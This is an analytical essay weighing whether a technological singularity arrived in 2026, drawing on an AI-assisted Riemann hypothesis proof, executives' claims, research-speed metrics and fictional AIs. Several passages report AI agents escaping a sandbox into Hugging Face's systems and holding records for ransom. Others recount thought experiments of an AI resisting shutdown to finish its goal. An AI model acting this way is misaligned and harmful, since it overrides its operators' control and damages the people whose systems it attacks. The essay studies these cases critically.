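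Having one computer check another's work is less circular than it may sound. An article in Hindustan Times points out that Lean's kernel is an older kind of program that follows its instructions literally, quite unlike a statistical AI model, and that people have written versions of it in several languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. The worry about circularity has a little more substance than the article suggests. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote one of the kernels, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent, under close human supervision. He also acknowledges that AI agents are very good at finding vulnerabilities in such software. But Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and both the official kernel and nanoda, an independently written one, accepted the Riemann proof. Even without con-leche, there would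 be very strong evidence that the Riemann proof is correct.

### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, told Hindustan Times that people know the proof is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is" (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements in more familiar terms, but does not yet prove any of them outright.

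Part of the difficulty was that the Lean code was untidy. In a post quoted by Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge wrote, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." He had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said that this had been a joke, though some news reports kept repeating the figure. Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, which is less than a two-hundredth the length of the original and passed six kernels. They also published a version of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be easier to read.

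It is too early to conclude that the proof is beyond human understanding. People have had only a few weeks with it, and so far they seem more like the medieval farmer than the goldfish, since they make progress when someone explains a piece. They had also predicted part of the result correctly, since most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. But they got the date wrong. Five weeks before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao thought a proof might come in 2050.

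The mathematician Eugenia Cheng doubts that the result counts as mathematics. Quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she likens it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a great achievement that has nothing to do with mountaineering. This is fair if the purpose of mathematics is for people to find proofs themselves. But the hundreds of theorems that assumed the hypothesis now hold without that assumption, however it was proved. Yates suggests that producing proofs may no longer be the bottleneck in mathematics. If so, the new bottleneck could be human understanding, which cannot be hurried.

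The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the problem. In its 4 December statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said it looked forward to the struggle for "rigorous human understanding". The prize rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and that no journal had yet published a complete account that people can read. A rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, more than 900 pages long and written without AI, is also unfinished.

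### From one theorem to everything else

It isn't yet clear which of Bostrom's three forms the proof resembles. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said OpenAI's earlier result used many things people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. That sounds like the work of a fast and very well-read mind. He thinks the new proof has quite different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is a deep new theory and how much relies on existing techniques. New theory would be better evidence of a gain in quality.

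The proof is also weak evidence of general superintelligence, because it comes from a single field. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because it needs no laboratory and a machine can use Lean to check its attempts, which isn't possible for a new drug or a peace treaty.

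Yudkowsky draws a more alarming conclusion. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. The argument has some force, since much of AI research is code and mathematics. But tests in AI research are slower and less certain than Lean's. A laboratory may have to train a large model for weeks to find out whether a new training method works at full size, and a good score might still be due to luck or to test questions that had leaked into the training data.

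Even a clear success there would not settle whether improvement sustains itself, nor would a single theorem, however hard. To judge that, we would need to know how much sooner Anthropic finishes its next model because of what this one can do.

### Consciousness, goals and escape

Alpöge wrote that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled" as they neared the end. He was describing his own admiration, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on whether Claude felt anything. None of the three senses of the singularity requires a machine to be conscious either.

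Greater ability and knowledge don't imply that a machine has goals of its own. A system might find excellent plans for whatever people ask and pursue nothing between requests. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, we can't infer from a machine's superintelligence what its goals are or whether they are good.

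The case for expecting an escape is more serious. Understanding AI recounts a thought experiment from *Superintelligence* in which people ask an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware to help. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more computing power and harder to achieve if the machine is switched off. A capable machine might therefore resist its operators just to finish its work, even if it didn't hate anyone or long for freedom.

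This argument assumes that the machine pursues its goal with few limits, plans well beyond the immediate request, and cares too little about what its plan would destroy. The definitions don't include these traits. Claude helped to prove the theorem without any such destruction, so the ability to find such a proof doesn't always come with them. But one case can't show that stronger systems with more freedom will lack them.

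A machine can also escape its limits without improving itself, as the model that broke into Hugging Face's computers did.

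## What would count as evidence

The same news can be good evidence for one kind of singularity and irrelevant to another, so the table covers each of the three senses separately.

| Sense of "singularity" | What would support a crossing | What would count against it | Often cited, but shows little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining improvement | Over several generations, AI improves at a rising percentage rate, and extra staff and hardware can't explain the rise | The rate stays flat or falls although AI does more and more of the research | One hard theorem, a security breach, a fast release schedule, the share of code that AI writes |
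| Limit on prediction | Forecasters with good records start to fail at questions they used to get right, and explanations afterwards don't help them | Dated forecasts come true as often as before | One surprise, or a feeling that everything moves too fast |
| Accelerating change | Growth in the whole economy's output or productivity speeds up for years | Growth stays near its rate of the last century | Rapid progress in one industry, or a curve that looks steep |

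The condition about staff and hardware is the hardest to meet in practice. If a laboratory triples its supply of chips and its AI then improves faster, the extra chips may account for all of the speedup.

The table has no row for consciousness because none of the three senses of "singularity" requires it. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of views on the singularity, does cover the topic.

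### The claims of 2026

On 20 May, after Google's developer conference, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports that he described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal rather than the event itself, so he wasn't announcing a crossing. His words best fit the singularity as self-sustaining improvement, though they don't exclude a limit on prediction. They are also very hard to refute, because "foothills" doesn't specify how soon the singularity would arrive.

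Elon Musk has been less cautious. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that he had been saying since January that the singularity had come. On 22 July, in response to a post about recent advances in AI, including the attack on Hugging Face, he wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity." Live Science takes him to mean the limit on prediction, but about a week later he gave a different reason, that AI "is already superhuman at many things". Superhuman ability isn't any of the three senses of the word, and chess programs have had it at one task for decades.

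In a podcast interview that appeared on 25 July, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and added, "This is the moment." Calling it a moment is odd, because his essay from the year before described a process that happens bit by bit. The essay also mentioned a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which Altman distinguished from an AI that updates its own code with complete autonomy. Early self-improvement is therefore probably the sense closest to what he meant, but a larval version can occur with feedback far below the critical value.

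Altman's version, described in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), is also hard to test. He expects people to remain in control and daily life to seem normal during the transformation, so anyone can treat each new capability as another sign of it. If a quiet year and a dramatic one both fit the claim, neither is evidence for it.

Musk returned to the subject on 22 November, two days after the Riemann proof was announced, saying that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcoming everyone to the singularity. El Cronista (2026) notes that he didn't identify the model or offer any specific evidence. The proof was the obvious occasion, as he had called it a feat of superintelligence the day before. He seems to have used "singularity" to mean the arrival of a superintelligence.

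### The replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Business Insider that he didn't believe AI had met the threshold and doubted Altman believed it either. As Shivam reports, Russell pointed to Altman's own statement a month earlier that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. His reply is strong because it refers to something OpenAI could count, but it isn't quite decisive, since the feedback could become strong enough while people still did much of the work.

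Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville told the same outlet that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He is right about the first sense of the word, because steady exponential growth can be extremely fast without its percentage rate ever increasing.

Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, reasoning that current systems lack continual learning. The loop is slower when models can't learn as they run, but lessons from research can still be built into new models, so the lack of continual learning doesn't show whether the feedback is above or below the critical value.

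James Barrat, an author who has warned about AI for years, was the only person in Shivam's account of these replies to agree with Altman. He cited the Hugging Face breach as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control", but OpenAI was still able to shut the models down. A gradual loss of control might be more worrying, and it needn't involve a break-in. In *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, an NDTV interview from November, Russell describes office workers who teach AI to do their jobs until it runs the organisation, and says the same could happen to governments and universities. Machines could gain control this way even if their makers never got any faster at building them.

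The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave the fullest reply in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complains that none of the executives has defined the word, then tries several definitions himself. If it means that technology has accelerated beyond human control, he answers that people can still switch the machines off. If it means that people merge with computers and become much cleverer, as Kurzweil told Time, they plainly haven't. If it means that we can no longer see into the future, Marcus doesn't think we are there yet. If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, he calls the idea laughable and lists ten tasks from his AGI bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, including writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and drafting persuasive legal briefs without invented cases. By his count, made before the Riemann proof, AI could do no more than two of the ten.

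Marcus also points to companies that boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. This is fair evidence against the idea that AI can already do anything an employee can. It is much weaker evidence against self-sustaining improvement, because a laboratory could be speeding up its own research while a bank rehires its call-centre staff. Marcus gives several definitions but never tests the one that has a critical value, namely whether each improvement in AI is making the next one come sooner.

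Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk in November in a post that NDTV (2026) quotes in full. He asked why, if superintelligence had arrived, there was still no "level-5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Other users replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training too, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Both replies have some merit, but Musk's claim still fails, because a machine that can't do an eight-year-old's chores doesn't excel in nearly every field. LeCun's examples don't rule out self-sustaining improvement, since designing a better AI doesn't require driving or doing chores.

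### How much research AI does

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates three beliefs that people often hold together: that AI will soon do most of the work of building AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. He points out that each belief combines claims about direction, speed and scale. Most published figures on AI research support the direction but leave the speed uncertain.

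The best-known figure is Anthropic's own count, by which Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merges into its products. But writing code may not have been what held the research up. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as compilers. A compiler translates a programmer's instructions into the code that a machine runs. Compilers have written nearly all such code for decades, so by a count of lines, computers automated most programming long ago without causing an intelligence explosion.

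Anthropic's index of research led by Claude is more relevant. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of the research. If that 26 per cent had once taken people 26 hours out of every 100, and Claude now did it in no time, the research would go about 35 per cent faster, provided nothing else changed. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, or smaller, if people spend hours checking its results.

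Shivam describes two experiments that compare Claude with human researchers. In the first, which tested speeding up the code that trains a model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made the code 52 times faster on average, and a skilled human made it about four times faster. In the second, teams of Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the starting performance and the best available, whereas two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic reported that its models still lag well behind in judging which goals to pursue, and said that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

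Axios describes the same division of labour across the industry, with people selecting the goals, validating the results and overseeing the computing infrastructure. If a result takes an afternoon to produce and a fortnight to validate, validation soon limits the pace of the work.

### Whether the research is speeding up

A more direct test would measure how much AI has changed the rate of progress. A laboratory could divide similar projects at random between teams using its newest model and teams using last year's, with the same number of people and chips on each side. If the first group finished in half the time, the newer model would have doubled the speed of work on those projects. A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the model's effect, because staff and hardware usually grow over the same period.

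A lasting doubling in speed would be impressive, but it would not count as a crossing, because progress could slow down again. The laboratory would have to repeat the experiment with later models and find that each further doubling took less time than the one before.

Small companies might be easier to study than large ones. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, left with several colleagues in August to start Discovery Loop. The company plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs. If it kept its staff and computing power constant and still improved faster each quarter, that would be better evidence than anything in the executives' remarks. It probably won't keep them constant, since Google is supplying computing power and investors are supplying money.

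Without such experiments, people look for a change in trends. The nonprofit METR measures tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them, and estimates the length of task a model completes at least half the time. According to Shivam, this time horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That is seven and a half doublings in about two years, or one every three months. This is very fast, but growth with a constant doubling time is only exponential. Evidence of a crossing would require doubling times that keep getting shorter.

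Doubling times did get shorter at one point. METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with more than twice that over the whole period since 2019. Spending on chips also rose a great deal in those years, so the change has more than one possible cause. In May, METR said that it considered values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A test with hardly any tasks longer than two days can't distinguish a model that can work alone for a week from one that can do so for a month. Recent models have reached that range, so a further steepening of the trend would now be difficult to see.

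The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a longer period. The best score began to rise nearly twice as fast in about April 2024, and since then it has climbed at a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year. If AI's growing share of the research had already made the feedback strong enough, we might expect the rise to speed up. The steady pace is therefore some evidence against a crossing, but it is weak. Points on the index are statistical units, so equal steps in points need not be equal steps in the ability to do research. Scores also lag behind changes in how the research is done, because a model that comes out in September is largely the product of work from earlier in the year, when Claude led much less of it.

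The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September that an intelligence explosion is not imminent, partly because he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His essay appeared on the blog of the economist Noah Smith. Smith summarised the debate on 20 November in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) and said he had grown doubtful that it was the right debate for people worried about safety. A flat result on real tasks deserves more weight than a rising score on artificial ones, since real tasks include the dull and awkward parts of research that tests leave out. But it measures what models can do, not how strong the feedback is.

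Some extrapolations in another September paper, by more than twenty researchers, suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. The paper calls these extrapolations tentative, but if they are right, the most important evidence about self-sustaining improvement doesn't exist yet.

### The economy

The natural place to look for accelerating change is the economy as a whole. Economists work out how much a fast-growing product adds to total growth by multiplying its share of spending by its growth rate. If computing makes up 5 per cent of spending and grows by 40 per cent a year, it adds 2 percentage points to growth. If its share rose to 50 per cent, it would add 20 points, enough to double the economy about every four years. But if people soon had all the computing they wanted and its share fell to 1 per cent, it would add less than half a point, even if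 it still grew by 40 per cent a year.

So a lot depends on demand elasticity, which is how much more of something people buy when its price falls. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) considers this the part of his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book most relevant to the present debate. He reprinted the review in October, remarking that it had previewed nearly all of today's claims and that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away.

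William Nordhaus, another economist, had earlier turned similar reasoning into tests for an economic singularity. If one were approaching, computers and other capital should be replacing more and more of the other inputs to production, productivity growth should be speeding up, and capital's share of income should be rising. He concluded from the data that the singularity was not near. That was before large language models came into wide use, so his conclusion is out of date for 2026, but the tests are still usable.

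Ordinary growth figures would probably react late. Axios points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to reorganise their work and people have to decide when to trust the machines. Marcus's rehired workers fit this pattern as well as they fit his own explanation. Growth figures are therefore good evidence that accelerating change hasn't reached the economy, but not that it hasn't begun in the laboratories.

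### Forecasts that fail

Yampolskiy told Popular Science that his own field already moves too quickly for him: "As an expert, you no longer know what the state of the art is." He was talking about the amount of work that AI researchers publish, and someone with a few free months could catch up on it, or at least on the important part. That is not yet the limit on prediction that Vinge described, which concerns events that people couldn't foresee even if they had read all the research.

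Single failed forecasts don't establish it either, because people have always both underestimated and overestimated the speed of progress. Terence Tao's guess of 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis was more than two decades too late because progress was faster than he expected. Musk, as Marcus notes, had promised AGI by 2025, but progress was slower than that.

Evidence of a limit on prediction would have to come from the record of a large group of forecasters. For example, events they called 70 per cent likely might suddenly go from happening about 70 per cent of the time to only 40 per cent, and more study might not improve the forecasts. A single failed forecast wouldn't be enough. In October the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner told an NDTV conference that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, which would put it between late 2027 and the spring of 2028. Marcus doesn't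 expect it this decade. Because they disagree, at least one of them will look wrong by 2030, even if the world is perfectly predictable.

### Feats, break-ins and release dates

One achievement shows a level of capability. Estimating a rate of progress takes two, and seeing whether that rate is rising takes at least three comparable achievements. People are tempted to overlook these requirements when they consider the mathematical results of 2026. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. In September, as *Is This the Singularity?* recounts, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The Riemann proof followed in November.

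Steady progress can produce a burst of three famous problems solved in five months, so the burst doesn't by itself show an explosion. Mathematicians had left many problems that were slightly too hard for them. If many of these were about equally hard, a steadily improving machine would solve none for years and then many in quick succession. A better sign of an explosion would be AI researchers finishing comparable projects sooner each time with the same resources.

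Security breaches are even weaker evidence, because how likely they are depends so much on the quality of the security. Hugging Face investigated the July attack, counted about 17,600 actions over several days, and found that the attackers changed tactics whenever they met an obstacle. The security firm Sysdig described an attack by another agent, which it named JADEPUFFER. The agent broke into a company, fixed its own failed login within 31 seconds and encrypted more than 1,300 records for ransom. Both attacks were alarmingly persistent, but Crowcroft considers the Hugging Face attack a failure to build a proper sandbox, the sealed environment in which engineers test a program. He says that he and his colleagues have built secure ones for Britain's health service. Marcus adds that a person at OpenAI started the exercise and that ordinary safeguards would have stopped it.

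A rough calculation shows how little such an event should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that self-sustaining improvement has begun. She thinks a breach like this has a 90 per cent chance of happening if it has, and a 60 per cent chance if it hasn't, since capable models and careless security are enough to cause one. After hearing of the breach, she should raise her estimate from 5 per cent to about 7. The numbers are invented, but anyone who thinks breaches were likely anyway should change their estimate by a similarly small amount.

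Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Fortune that escaping the sandbox would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and that "didn't happen at all". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge reached a similar conclusion about the goals, since the models never stopped trying to maximise the score that people had given them. Jackson's standard is stricter than the first sense requires. By "self-sustain" he seems to mean that a machine can keep itself running, but improvement can sustain itself in a laboratory where people set every goal and supply the electricity.

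Release schedules are weak evidence of a singularity because companies choose what to call a new version. A company that splits a large yearly update into six small ones will release models much more often but make the same progress. An accelerating schedule can also level off. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model, then 73, so each gap was about 40 per cent of the one before. If the pattern had continued, the company would have released infinitely many models within the next 50 days, a finite-time blow-up like von Foerster's doomsday. Instead, the gap settled at an average of roughly 60 days in 2026.

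### Why the date may come late

Vinge expected the event that would set off the singularity to be a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". They might also not notice it for some time, especially if the feedback were only just strong enough.

Under Davidson and Houlden's median values, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 3.4 per cent less time than the one before. If the first took six months, the eighth would take a little under five months and would end about three and a half years after the start. If researchers could measure each doubling time only to within about 10 per cent, they couldn't tell the shortening from chance until roughly then, years after the crossing. Under full automation, the wait would be shorter because the first doubling might take only a few weeks, but researchers would still need about eight doublings.

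Strong feedback would be much easier to spot than weak feedback. In *Twelve Weeks*, Ada could have noticed after two or three of Tern's rewrites that they were getting shorter. A crossing by a wide margin might therefore be obvious within weeks, but experts might argue for years about a narrow one.

Economists accept this kind of delay with recessions and don't confuse the date of the announcement with the date the recession began. The committee that dates American recessions often announces the starting month long after it has passed, because early figures are unreliable and one bad month may not be the start of a recession.

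The claims Altman and Musk made in 2026 could therefore turn out to be right about the date. If improvement proves to have been self-sustaining since July, historians may well date the crossing to that summer. But neither man could have known this from a breach or a theorem, so he would have been right by luck.

### Skynet, Wintermute and the operating systems in *her*

A story can provide better evidence than the real world does, because its narrator can give the dates of successive improvements. The stories featuring the three best-known candidates don't include these dates.

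| AI | Self-sustaining improvement | Limit on prediction | Accelerating change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | Undetermined | Surprised its operators, but not crossed in the demanding sense | Undetermined |
| Wintermute | Undetermined after one merger | Not crossed before the merger, undetermined afterwards | No sign of it |
| The operating systems in *her* | Recursive self-improvement, but undetermined whether it sustains itself | Apparently crossed for Theodore, undetermined for others | No sign of it |

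The case for Skynet rests on the "geometric rate" at which it learns, which would put it at the critical value rather than above it. The Terminator also never explains whether learning made Skynet better at learning, and the loop through the damaged chip doesn't improve anything either. Nothing in the film establishes that Skynet was redesigning itself in August 1997, though viewers who assume so may be right about what a film-maker would have said if asked.

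Skynet surprised the people who tried to switch it off, but the Terminator can explain Skynet's strategy to a boy in a couple of sentences, and the boy understands it at once. That makes the operators more like the medieval farmer than the goldfish, because they simply didn't know that the machine would defend itself. The film shows the technology of the 1990s and that of 2029, which includes intelligent robots and time travel. Two points can't show whether progress between them kept accelerating or came in one burst. The immediate effect on human civilisation was collapse.

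Wintermute more clearly makes a crossing in the ordinary sense of the word, because it breaks through a legal and technical barrier and becomes part of a larger mind. But this is a single improvement that depends on human help. Gibson doesn't say whether the combined mind then improved itself, or how quickly. The Turing police evidently fear that such machines would grow more intelligent, and their fear is evidence of what people in the novel believe.

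Before the merger, Wintermute manipulates Case without telling him the whole plan, but he and the reader can follow the plan once they have the facts. After the merger, Gibson says almost nothing about the new mind's further aims, so a reader can't tell whether they are beyond human understanding or Case just didn't ask about them. Nothing in the closing pages suggests that technology has begun to advance faster.

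Of the three, the operating systems have the strongest claim to recursive self-improvement, since they write their own upgrade, which frees them from matter. If the film showed a second upgrade that came sooner than the first, and a third sooner still, the group would have crossed the threshold of self-sustaining improvement. Samantha says that she is evolving in every moment, which could describe a steady pace or a rising one. Her thousands of simultaneous conversations show how much she can do at once, but not how fast she is improving.

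Samantha does better on the limit on prediction. Theodore doesn't foresee that she will leave, and she can't make him understand where she is going, as the goldfish comparison requires. But the evidence comes from one distressed man, and Jonze never shows her trying to explain it to a physicist or to the engineers who built her. The operating systems take whatever they have discovered with them, and the city Theodore sees from the roof afterward seems no different from before.
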